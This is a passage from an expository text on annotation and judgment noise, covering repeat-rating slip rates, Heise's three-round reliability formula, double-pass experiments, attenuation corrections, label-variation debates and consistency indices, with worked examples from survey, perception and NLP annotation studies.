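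More repeats also remove the need to assume that slips are equally likely in both directions. Two ratings per item provide only two useful figures, the share of "yes" labels and the share of items whose label changed. That is too few to estimate three unknowns, which are the true share of "yes" items and separate slip rates for "yes" and "no". In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) had 220 people judge each problem four times, which was enough to estimate two error rates for each problem.

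### Using three rounds

A third round helps to separate random inconsistency from drifting views, and the sociologist David Heise published a formula for this in 1969. It uses the correlations between three rounds of numerical ratings, where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between rounds 1 and 2, and so on.

If *R* is the reliability, which the formula treats as the same in every round, and *s* is the correlation between a rater's true views in one round and the next, then *r*₁₂ = *R* × *s*₁₂ and *r*₂₃ = *R* × *s*₂₃. The correlation across both intervals is *r*₁₃ = *R* × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everything except the reliability:

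reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

| | *r*₁₂ | *r*₂₃ | *r*₁₃ | Reliability | Stability of views between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views stay the same | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Views drift | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The first two rounds alone give 0.72 in both cases.

The same reasoning works for yes/no labels if changes of mind are independent and equally likely in either direction. If *a* is the agreement between two rounds and *e* is the slip rate, 2*a* − 1 replaces the correlation, and the formula gives (1 − 2*e*)² instead of the reliability. For example, suppose agreement is 75.6% between neighbouring rounds and 70.5% between the first and third. The formula gives 0.512 × 0.512 / 0.41 = 0.64, so the slip rate is 10%. Using only the first two rounds would give 14%.

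In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applied Heise's formula to a test of family planning knowledge that 74 adults took before a training course, straight after it and six months later. The formula gives a reliability of 0.98, even though the correlation between the first two tests was only 0.59, which on its own would suggest a poor test. A reliability of 0.98 would mean that almost all of the inconsistency came from real changes in what people knew, which is plausible because the training took place between those two tests.

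However, the estimate is sensitive to sampling error. The other two correlations work out to about 0.50 and 0.30. If the 0.30 had been 0.40, the reliability would have been 0.74, and a sampling error of that size is not unusual with 74 people. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, the sampling error can be very large when views change a lot between rounds.

Larger studies can also produce impossible estimates. *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items* (Hout and Hastings, 2012) applied the method to 265 items from the General Social Survey, using interviews with the same Americans in 2006, 2008 and 2010. The median reliability was 0.92 for facts, 0.71 for beliefs and values, and 0.66 for attitudes. Reliability can't exceed 1, but the estimates for five items were close to 1.1 and one was 10.0. An estimate of 10 requires *r*₁₃, the correlation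 between the first and third interviews, to be 0.1 or less. That item concerned confidence in the executive branch, and the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the second and third interviews, which probably explains the weak correlation.

The formula also assumes that a person's view in round 1 affects round 3 only through round 2. Hout and Hastings suspect this assumption failed for employment during the recession, because people who had jobs in 2006 and lost them by 2008 were probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than people who had been out of work all along. That pattern raises *r*₁₃ and makes accurate answers look unreliable. Hout and Hastings (2016) again found low reliability for unemployment and hours worked in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*. An annotator who tries a stricter standard in round 2 and abandons it in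 round 3 would cause the same problem.

Researchers can check the method by including questions whose true answers can't change, such as where a person was born. The stability of these answers should be 1, and the survey's estimates for fixed demographic and religious facts were close to 1.

### Double-pass experiments

Perception researchers can repeat items within minutes because their items are almost impossible to remember. In a typical experiment, a participant looks at two patches of random visual static and picks the one that contains a faint pattern. Later the researchers repeat the trials with exactly the same static, without the participant knowing. People usually give the same answer about three times out of four.

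Researchers call this a double-pass experiment. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* explains that any inconsistency in responses to identical stimuli must come from the observer. This source of variation, usually called internal noise, includes lapses of attention and wrong key presses as well as random brain activity.

To convert repeat agreement into an amount of internal noise, researchers assume that each stimulus produces an impression of a certain strength. Every presentation adds fresh random noise to the impression, and the participant picks whichever of the two seems stronger. Let σ be the spread of the internal noise divided by the spread of the impressions themselves. If neither stimulus contains a real signal and the participant has no preference for the first or second, the model implies

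repeat agreement = ½ + arcsin(1 / (1 + σ²)) / π

| Internal noise (σ) | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 56% |

*Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* applied this model to social judgments, using a version that also allows for a habit of choosing the first or second sound. *How Noisy is Lexical Decision?* applied the model to deciding whether a string of letters is a word, and cites a precision of about 10% to 20% for estimates of this kind.

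Inconsistent answers could also come from a guessing strategy. An observer who is 70% sure that the pattern is on the left might choose left 70% of the time instead of every time. *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making* tested this idea. Observers who guessed this way and had no internal noise would appear about twice as noisy on trials they got right 58% of the time as on trials they got right 75% of the time. The three people in the experiment appeared about equally noisy at every level of difficulty, so this strategy alone can't explain their inconsistency.

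### Close calls and missing opinions

In the double-pass model, a rater's answer can easily change on a close call but hardly ever changes on a clear case, whereas the slip formula gives every item the same chance of a slip. The double-pass model seems more realistic for most judgments.

Data from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fit this pattern. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices:

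| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| One answer slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| One answer much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

People failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences after only three days. With so few judgments, the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. The percentages also don't convert directly into slip rates, because switching to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat.

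When a rater's scores for the same item vary, the rater may sometimes have no settled answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined the kind of ratings that developers use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's preferences. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same routine greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

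The researchers looked at 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the annotator had no real preference, and 14 as preferences the annotator made up on the spot. For example, one annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers attributed four cases to measurement failures, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view.

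These proportions don't apply to repeated ratings in general, because the researchers chose cases with large differences. They also inferred the causes from the content of the exchanges. An annotator may have a stable opinion of a greeting but not know what score to give it.

The paper also argues that less consistent annotators' ratings lean in one direction. In a separate dataset, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

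### Three readings of the Sumerian myths

The slip formula also treats every change as a separate event, which poorly fits the judgments of an expert who divided and labelled three Sumerian myths. Shvets reported the results in October 2026. The expert read each myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart, and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The table gives the kappa between readings and how often a function began one step earlier or later than in another reading. A step is the text between two neighbouring boundaries.

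| Myth | Kappa for boundaries | Kappa for labels | One-step shifts | Shifts expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inanna and Enki* | 0.73 | 0.29 | 16 | 15.4 |
| *Inanna's Descent* | 0.66 | 0.20 | 30 | 12.0 |
| *Gudea Cylinders* | 0.47 | 0.17 | 32 | 17.9 |

In two of the myths, one-step shifts were about twice as common as chance would predict, but shifts of two or three steps were no more common than expected by chance. This pattern suggests that the reader kept roughly the same story in mind but changed where each stage began, because independent slips would not produce it. *Inanna and Enki* had no excess of one-step shifts, although the reader sometimes used the same two functions in the opposite order there.

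The low kappas for labels probably exaggerate how many separate decisions changed. Shvets compared the readings line by line for two of the myths and block by block for the third, so moving the start of one function can change the labels of many lines. The scheme named the categories without defining them, which left the reader plenty of room to reinterpret them. Unfamiliarity does not explain the changes, because the reader had invented the categories.

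Shvets noticed the shifts before designing the test for them, which makes a chance pattern more likely to look meaningful. Shvets suggests testing more readers and also repeating the labeling after a short interval. If the labels shifted just as much within days, the passages would probably be ambiguous, but if they shifted only over months, the reader would more likely have changed their interpretation.

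## Telling random slips from stable differences of view

When two raters disagree about an item, they may hold different views that each would repeat if asked again, or one of them may have slipped. Agreement between raters doesn't distinguish these cases on its own, but combining it with how consistently each rater repeats their own ratings gives an estimate of how often the raters would disagree if nobody slipped.

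### Combining the two kinds of agreement

In the hate speech study, annotators gave 74.5% of the texts the same label twice, and different annotators agreed with each other 64.2% of the time. Suppose all annotators slip equally often and independently, and let *d* be the share of texts on which two annotators' settled labels differ.

If two annotators have the same settled label for a text, they are in the same position as one annotator labelling it twice, so their recorded labels match 74.5% of the time. If their settled labels differ, the recorded labels match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 25.5% of the time. Therefore

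agreement between raters = 0.745(1 − *d*) + 0.255*d* = 0.745 − 0.49*d*

Setting this equal to 0.642 gives *d* = 0.21, so the annotators' settled labels would differ on about 21% of the texts.

The annotators disagreed 35.8% of the time. Without slips, they would have disagreed 21% of the time. If they had all shared the same settled labels but still slipped, they would have disagreed 25.5% of the time. The 21% is twice the 10-point gap between within-person and between-person agreement because slips also hide differences of view. When two people who see a text differently record the same label, one of them has slipped.

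With more than two categories, the result also depends on which wrong category a rater slips into. The pathologists described earlier repeated their own classification 67% of the time and agreed with each other 55% of the time. If their slips were spread evenly over the other four classes, their settled classifications would differ on about 20% of the slides.

### The same correction for scores

For numerical scores, the equivalent is the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Let *r*₁₂ be the correlation between two raters' scores, and let *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ be each rater's correlation with their own repeat scores. The estimated correlation between their settled scores is

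*r*₁₂ / √(*r*₁₁ × *r*₂₂)

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Random fluctuations in one rater's scores are unrelated to the other rater's scores, so they add nothing to the covariance. But they increase each rater's standard deviation, which makes the correlation too low. The standard deviation of the first rater's settled scores is √*r*₁₁ times that of their recorded scores, and for the second rater the factor is √*r*₂₂. The formula divides the correlation by both factors to undo the effect.

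Suppose two examiners' marks correlate at 0.52, and their correlations with their own earlier marks are 0.80 and 0.60. Correcting for each examiner's inconsistency gives a correlation of 0.52 / √(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.75. The examiners' settled opinions differ, but less than their marks do.

The same correction works for yes/no labels, with twice the agreement minus one replacing each correlation. In the hate speech study, this gives 0.284 / 0.49 = 0.58, so *d* is (1 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.21, as before. The correction also works for two raters who slip at different rates. For example, two raters who repeat 90.5% and 68% of their own labels should agree on 77% of items if their settled labels are identical.

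### What can distort the estimate

Sampling error in both kinds of agreement carries over into the estimate. In the hate speech study, repeat agreement has a margin of error of seven points either way, so *d* could be anywhere from 9% to 27%, even with agreement between annotators held at 64.2%.

Breaking the assumptions pushes the estimate in a predictable direction:

| What happens | Effect on the estimated difference in settled labels |
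|---|---|
| Raters remember their first answers | Too high |
| Some raters slip much more often than others | Too high |
| Raters change their minds between rounds | Too low |
| Something in one round misleads everyone in the same way | Too low |
| Slips and differences of view occur on the same items | Too low |

Slips and settled differences of view probably often fall on the same texts, since a confusing text makes both more likely. Suppose that annotators slip 5% of the time on the easy half of the texts and 29% on the hard half. If their settled labels differ on 15% of the easy texts and 50% of the hard ones, the study would still find repeat agreement of about 74.5% and agreement between annotators of about 64.2%. But their settled labels would differ on 32.5% of all the texts, well above the estimated 21%.

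The second distortion also matters in the hate speech study, where annotators' repeat agreement ranged from 20% to 92%. The distortion would be smaller if *d* were calculated separately for each pair of annotators, leaving out the one whose answers don't fit the slip model.

The correction for scores has similar weaknesses, and it can produce correlations above 1, which are impossible. If two raters correlate at 0.55 with each other but only at 0.50 with themselves, the corrected correlation is 1.10. Sampling error can cause this, and so can a change of opinion between rounds, because it lowers the raters' correlations with themselves. Like any correlation, the corrected one also doesn't reflect level noise.

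Even an accurate estimate would count some mistakes as differences of view. A rater who misunderstood the instructions on the first day and never noticed will make the same mistake consistently, so it will look like a stable difference of view.

### The reliability-stability matrix

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using the two kinds of agreement to diagnose individual items. In their matrix, "reliability" means agreement between annotators and "stability" means agreement with oneself:

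| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement with oneself | Subjective: annotators hold different views | Straightforward |
| Low agreement with oneself | Ambiguous or difficult, or poor annotation | Systematic errors, or a change in values over time |

They tested it on the contested items described earlier, 50 from each of four tasks. Two tasks were social: judging whether a text is offensive and whether its sentiment is positive, negative or neither. The other two were linguistic. In the entailment task, annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the anaphora task, they decided whether an expression refers to something. The results cover the 16 annotators who completed everything. The last column of the table applies the calculation above, assuming that slips are spread evenly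 over the other labels:

| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with oneself | Estimated difference in settled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense | 68.3% | 74.4% | 13% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 10% |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 24% |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 7% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | |

Annotators contradicted themselves almost as often as they contradicted each other, even on items chosen because people had disagreed about them. Slips alone could account for most of the disagreement in every task except entailment. The estimates are rough and probably too low, because slips and differences of view are both more common on hard items.

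All the annotators were inconsistent, not just a few careless ones. Their repeat agreement ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, and with 200 items each, chance could explain much of the difference between them.

The matrix classed 20% of the entailment items as subjective, compared with 18% of the offense items and 10% of the items in each of the other two tasks. Entailment also ranks first in the estimates in the last column. Abercrombie and colleagues had expected social tasks to be more subjective than linguistic ones such as entailment.

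To check the matrix, two postdoctoral researchers in computational linguistics sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. If the matrix worked, the items they called subjective should have had higher repeat agreement than those they called ambiguous. There was no significant relationship between their categories and the two kinds of agreement (*p* = 0.26). Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment failed to validate their theory.

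The failure is hard to interpret because the two experts agreed so little on the categories that even a perfect measure of subjectivity couldn't match them closely. Their kappa was 0.47 for entailment, 0.26 for offense, 0.11 for sentiment and 0.02 for anaphora. They settled their differences by discussion with a third researcher.

The item scores were noisy too, because each item's repeat agreement came from only 16 people. If every item had the same true repeat agreement, the measured figures would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The actual standard deviation was 16. Some items must therefore have ended up in the wrong row of the matrix by chance, and moving the line between "high" and "low" would reclassify others.

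A larger experiment could fix these problems, but the bottom-left cell would still combine ambiguous items, difficult items and careless work. Raters may also change their answers because they see the case for two readings, so low repeat agreement isn't always a sign of error. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know why a rater chose a label.

### Asking raters to review their own labels

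Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected those reasons in *VARIERR NLI*. For their dataset, VariErr, described earlier, four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences, again for the entailment task. The pairs came from a collection of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The four annotators could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, which produced 1,933 labels with reasons. They later judged the pooled labels and reasons.

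At least a month later, each annotator saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts the reason they wrote. If at least one of them does, the label stands, even when the others reject it.

According to the first sentence of one pair, newspaper preprints can cost just 5 or 6 cents each. The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two annotators wrote that the first sentence gives no upper limit, so the second neither follows from it nor contradicts it. A third chose contradiction because the price was in cents, not dollars, and a fourth chose entailment. Both later rejected their own reasons, so their labels count as errors. Two of the other annotators still accepted the argument for contradiction,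 but under this definition only its author's approval could have kept the label from counting as an error.

On review, annotators stood by 88.6% of the reasons they had given for their labels. Counting each different label once per item, the review removed 129 of the 878 labels on the 500 items as errors. This left an average of 1.50 acceptable labels per item, down from 1.76. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so the review removed about a quarter of the disagreement, measured relative to chance.

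Keeping only labels accepted by at least two of the other three annotators raised alpha further, to 0.69. But that rule removes unpopular labels whether or not they are wrong, so agreement was bound to rise.

A label's popularity was a poor guide to whether it was an error. A hundred crowdworkers had labelled the same items in an earlier project, and of the 100 VariErr labels they had chosen least often, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. The annotators' judgments of each other's reasons were a better guide. Of the 100 labels they accepted least, 47 were errors, but the annotators who had given the other 53 stood by them. GPT-4, the best AI model in this 2024 test, found 46 errors.

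The review can wrongly count a label as an error. Annotators read everyone else's arguments before judging, so some may have changed their minds about a label that had been their settled view. Others may have rejected a badly worded reason while still believing the label. The review can also miss real errors, because an annotator who consistently misunderstood the task would approve their own mistake.

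### A variance model of the same data

Chew and colleagues used these judgments to test whether the entailment task behaves as if each item has one true label or as if each annotator has their own. They modelled the chance that a judge (an annotator in the second round) accepts a label and its reason, and estimated how much that chance varies from four sources. The variances are on a logarithmic scale of odds:

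| Source | What varies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Item | How readily everyone accepts the labels for an item | 0.94 |
| Judge | How readily a judge accepts labels in general | 1.16 |
| Labeller | How acceptable an annotator's labels are in general | 0.02 |
| Labeller-judge pair | How readily a judge accepts one particular annotator's labels | 0.23 |

According to Chew and colleagues, if there is a single truth, the item variance should be far larger than the other three. If truth is individual, the labeller and pair variances should be far larger than the item variance. They conclude that the data favor individual truth, but the labeller and pair variances add up to only 0.25, about a quarter of the item variance, so the data fail their own test for it. The data also fail the test for a single truth, because the judge variance is the largest of the four.

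Their argument relies on that judge variance, which they describe as a sign of stable individual tendencies. But the variance measures leniency, the equivalent of level noise. If one judge accepts almost any reason and another accepts only careful ones, the variance will be large even if they would label every item identically. The estimate also comes from only four people, so the true value could easily be less than half the estimate or several times larger.

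Chew and colleagues call the pair variance the hallmark of human label variation because it shows that some annotators consistently accept each other's reasoning. However, in four of the 16 pairs, annotators are judging their own work. If people favor their own reasons, those four pairs would raise the variance even without groups of like-minded annotators. Chew and colleagues caution that shared training or shortcuts could produce the same pattern, and they call the result evidence for human label variation rather than proof.

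The model also has no rater-by-item term, the part of a score that reflects how one rater responds to one item. Two raters can agree about most items and still read a few differently, each with good reason, and those differences would affect this part of the score most directly.

Two further results from Chew and colleagues are weaker than they look. They report variation between "trials" as evidence of occasion noise, but the two trials are different ways of scoring the same label, so nobody judged anything twice. They also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, which suggests that people saw their own readings as coherent even when others disagreed. But part of this link follows from how ambiguity is defined. An item counts as ambiguous if annotators accepted more than one label for it, so an annotator who stands by an unusual label can make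 the item ambiguous.

The review's direct results are better evidence that several labels can be defensible, because people still defended different labels after reading the arguments against them. A stronger study would have many more annotators and ask them to label the items again from scratch as well as review their old reasons.

### Judgment policies and the lens model

Psychologists were separating inconsistency from differences of view decades before *Noise* appeared. *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) responds to the book from that tradition, which began with Egon Brunswik's "lens model". In this model, people judge something they can't observe directly by combining several imperfect clues, called cues. In 1955 Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical psychologists who estimated patients' intelligence from inkblot tests.

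To find out how a rater weighs the facts of a case, a researcher collects the rater's judgments of many cases and fits a regression, an equation that predicts the judgments from those facts. The weights in the equation describe the rater's "judgment policy". For example, one judge might add four years to a sentence for a weapon and one year for a long criminal record, while another might add one year for the weapon and four for the record. The correlation between the equation's predictions and the actual judgments, written *R*s, measures how closely the rater follows the policy.

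For two raters, the lens model equation is

agreement ≈ *G* × *R*s₁ × *R*s₂

Agreement here is the correlation between their judgments, and *G* is the correlation between the predictions of their two equations, so it measures how similar their policies are. The same level of agreement can arise in very different ways:

| | Similarity of policies (*G*) | Consistency of each rater (*R*s) | Agreement |
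|---|---|---|---|
| Same policy, applied erratically | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Different policies, applied steadily | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Dhami and Olsson (2008), in *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm*, use the term "false disagreement" for raters who agree in principle but not in practice. Agreement can also be false. If older offenders always have longer records, a judge who cares only about age and one who cares only about the record will give similar sentences, which hides the difference between their policies.

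The mix of random slips and stable differences can change while the amount of disagreement stays the same. Dhami and Olsson describe experiments in which researchers trained two people to use different cues and then asked them to make joint decisions. The participants' policies grew more alike, but they applied them less consistently because they gave up their old policies faster than they learned new ones. They disagreed about as much as before, even though they now largely agreed in principle.

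### Why the residual is not just occasion noise

Doherty and colleagues estimate occasion noise as 1 − *R*s², the share of variation in a rater's judgments that the equation doesn't explain. The estimate is accurate only if the equation captures everything stable about how the rater judges.

Suppose a judge always gives ten years to offenders who have both a weapon and a long record, and two years to everyone else. If the four combinations of the two facts are equally common, an equation that adds a fixed amount for each fact explains only two-thirds of the variation in sentences. The remaining third would count as occasion noise, even though the judge would give the same case the same sentence every time.

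The full lens model equation has a second term for agreement that the regressions miss:

agreement = *G* × *R*s₁ × *R*s₂ + *C* × √(1 − *R*s₁²) × √(1 − *R*s₂²)

*C* is the correlation between the two raters' residuals, the parts of their judgments that their equations don't predict. If two judges both follow the rule about weapons and records, their sentences are identical and agreement is 1. The first term contributes 0.67 of that, and the second, with *C* equal to 1, contributes the other 0.33. *Determinants of linear judgment* notes that *C* can differ from zero when the researcher leaves out a cue or when raters combine cues in ways a simple equation can't represent.

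Doherty and colleagues drop the second term because it is usually small. But a *C* of zero doesn't prove that the residuals are random. Two raters might each have stable habits that the equations miss, and if those habits are unrelated, the residuals won't correlate.

In one study that Doherty and colleagues describe, 16 insurance managers judged job applicants from files with 66 cues each. The researchers fitted an equation to each manager's judgments and tested it on cases they had not used to fit it. The *R*s ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, so the equations left between 51% and 80% of the variation in judgments unexplained. Doherty and colleagues cite this as an example of people applying their policies with low to moderate consistency. But with 66 cues and only 200 files to estimate the weights, the equation would predict imperfectly even for a manager who applied the same policy every time.

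Having raters score the same cases twice helps separate noise from stable judgment that the equation misses. If a rater's equation explains 50% of the variation and the rater's two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, then about 20% of the variation is occasion noise. The other 30% is stable but missing from the equation. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* describes a study with a suitable design, in which 33 students rated 50 hypothetical power and utility plants twice, two weeks apart. The researchers separately measured the consistency of the students' actual ratings and of the equations' predictions.

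Consistency depends on the rater, but also on how uncertain the task is and how many cues there are (Brunswik Society, 2025).

### Noise or policy

Doherty and colleagues accept that occasion noise is a problem, and say that research in their tradition shows it is pervasive. But they object to the term "stable pattern noise". They argue that what Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call noise is a judgment policy that reflects the rater's goals, values, training and experience, and that the differences between raters "often reflect the grounds for honest differences of opinion".

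A rater's policy includes everything systematic in their judgments, even what all raters share. Stable pattern noise is only the part of that policy that differs from other raters' policies. If every judge gives robbers longer sentences than fraudsters, that tendency is part of each judge's policy but is not noise. In the 1981 sentencing study, stable pattern noise would include judges' differing reactions to the type of crime.

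Some evidence suggests that people can recognize their own policies. Forty accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, and researchers worked out how much weight each student gave to 19 features of the jobs. Eleven students later tried to pick out their own set of weights from all 40. Seven succeeded, when chance would usually produce none, so the students were not responding at random. This doesn't show that their policies were defensible, because people can recognize a prejudice as easily as a considered opinion.

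Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein can accept that a rater's policy is honest and still call differences between raters noise, because some organizations owe people the same answer whichever employee handles the case. *Signal failure* (2021), Prospect's review of their book *Noise*, questions the word "noise" where there is no true signal to obscure, but agrees that inconsistent criminal sentences are unfair.

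The US agency that regulates trucking companies had a similar problem with its fines. Its investigators set them using their own judgment, and the same violation could bring different fines depending on who assessed it. In 2005 the agency had investigators from all regions judge the same cases independently. A team including a co-author of Doherty and colleagues' paper then showed them how much they disagreed and how differently they weighed factors such as culpability and past conduct. After several rounds of discussion and field tests, the investigators settled on a common model, which the agency built into software for calculating fines.

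The differences were honest disagreements, as Doherty and colleagues say, but they were also unwanted, because a company's fine shouldn't depend on which investigator it is assigned. The choice of term still matters, because if the investigators had seen the differences purely as noise, they might have averaged their fines without asking why they differed.

### What each side would count as an error

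Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in labels. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. She treats slips of attention as errors, but counts an annotator's uncertainty as a source of legitimate variation.

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why an item may have no single true label. The instructions may leave the task unclear, or people who fully understand it may reasonably differ. The wording of a question can also affect people's answers even when the facts don't change. In one study the paper cites, people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code banned.

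These positions agree about some cases and differ about others:

| | Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, where answers should be uniform | Doherty and colleagues | Human label variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater clicks the wrong answer | Occasion noise | Inconsistency | Error |
| A rater wavers between two plausible readings | Occasion noise | Inconsistency | Possibly legitimate variation |
| A rater consistently gives one fact more weight than others do | Stable pattern noise | A judgment policy, possibly an honest difference | Legitimate if the reading is defensible |
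| A rater consistently misreads the instructions | Level or stable pattern noise | Part of the rater's policy until someone examines it | Error |

Everyone counts the wrong click as an error. The raters in the last two rows look the same in the data because both repeat their own labels and disagree with other people. To tell them apart, someone has to compare their reasons with what the task was meant to measure.

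The majority's label isn't always the better one. Fleisig and colleagues point out that an annotator whose labels are far from the average may belong to the community a text is about and understand the text better than the other annotators do. They also describe Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked wrong because some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English translations. The labels were mistakes if a company wanted the English categories, even though the workers may have used the Spanish words correctly.

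*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) studied people who labelled videos with the help of AI suggestions. It warns that higher agreement could mean less arbitrary variation in where people mark the start and end of an event, or the loss of meaningful differences between them.

One way to look for legitimate differences is to see whether people with similar backgrounds agree. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove unreliable labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. On artificial data with known right answers, the model recovered those answers better than traditional ways of combining labels. In real projects, it is harder to know which groups matter. Fleisig and colleagues report that race helped to predict disagreement about hate speech in one study, while gender and education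 did not. Opinions about whether toxic content online is a problem were also a strong predictor.

A rater whose view is unusual within every group may look careless, and knowing their background won't help tell the difference. Repeat labels can distinguish this dissenter from a careless worker who clicks at random, because only the dissenter will keep giving the same answers. But a careless worker who always clicks the same button will also be consistent. Attention checks with clear-cut answers, which Fleisig and colleagues also recommend, would expose that worker without penalizing the dissenter.

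## Why consistent judgments can still be wrong

Measures of consistency only compare judgments with each other, so they can't detect a mistake that all the judgments share. The worker who always clicks the same button is an extreme case of this problem.

### Shared mistakes and fixed mistakes

If two raters are each right 80% of the time on yes/no questions and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of items, and those items count as agreement. Two raters who always give the wrong answer agree 100% of the time. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) uses this case to argue that high agreement doesn't guarantee good labels. It also describes a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

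Asking the same person again doesn't show whether their answers are correct. A rater who answers "no" to everything is consistent, and will even be right 95% of the time if only 5% of items are truly "yes". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* gives the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behavior, but whose predictions have no connection with reality.

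Inconsistency is more informative about accuracy than consistency is, because it limits how many labels can be right. Suppose each question has one right answer and a rater repeats 82% of their yes/no labels. By the slip-rate formula, at most about 90% of the rater's labels can be right. If the rater repeated every label, their accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Dividing discrimination by inconsistency

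In 2003 the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess experts when nobody knows the right answers. They reasoned that a good judge responds differently to different items and similarly to the same item. Their index, which also bears the name of the statistician William Cochran, combines the two:

Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index = discrimination / inconsistency

For numerical scores, discrimination is the mean square between items, and inconsistency is the mean square between repeated scores of the same item. Suppose three raters each score four essays twice, and the essays improve steadily from the first to the fourth:

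| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A grades by content | 1, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 7 | 9, 7 | 13.3 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Rater B grades by length | 5, 6 | 1, 2 | 7, 8 | 3, 4 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 26.7 |
| Rater C gives everything 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

For Rater A, the sum of squares between essays is 40 with three degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 13.3. The sum of squares between repeated scores is 8 with four degrees of freedom, so the mean square is 2.

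The index detects Rater C, whose perfect consistency comes from ignoring the essays. But it ranks Rater B far above Rater A, because length is easy to judge consistently and the index does not measure quality. It also stays the same if a rater adds three points to every score or reverses the scale. Weiss and Shanteau accept this limit and treat a high index as necessary but not sufficient for expertise.

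Tests on tasks with measurable accuracy suggest that the index reflects some real skill. When twelve experienced golfers putted at a target from different distances, their ranking on the index correlated at 0.68 with their ranking for accuracy. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was about 0.5. However, everyone in these experiments knew what they were aiming for. The index is least trustworthy when raters may be aiming at the wrong thing, as Rater B was.

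### When less noise means more mistakes

Kahneman's claim that reducing noise improves accuracy is true if accuracy means low mean squared error and the bias stays the same. It can be false for yes/no decisions, even when the bias doesn't change.

Suppose an exam paper deserves 60 marks and the pass mark is 50, but examiners give it 45 on average. If their marks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 31% of examiners will pass it. If training then halves the standard deviation to 5, only about 16% will. The mean squared error falls from 325 to 250, but the candidate is about half as likely to get the pass they deserve, because fewer marks are far enough above the average to reach 50.

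Majority voting can have the same effect. Suppose that on a certain kind of item, each rater is right only 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if at least three of them are. The probability is 13.2% for exactly three, 2.8% for four and 0.2% for all five, or about 16% in total. Larger panels do worse, but agree with each other more:

| Raters on the panel | Panel is right | Two such panels agree |
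|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 58% |
| 3 | 22% | 66% |
| 5 | 16% | 73% |
| 11 | 8% | 86% |

Voting changes the bias, so this result is consistent with the error equation. If the right answer is "yes" and "yes" counts as 1, single raters average 0.30 and panels of five average 0.16, which is further from the correct value of 1. Reporting the share of "yes" votes instead of the majority answer would reduce the noise and keep the average at 0.30.

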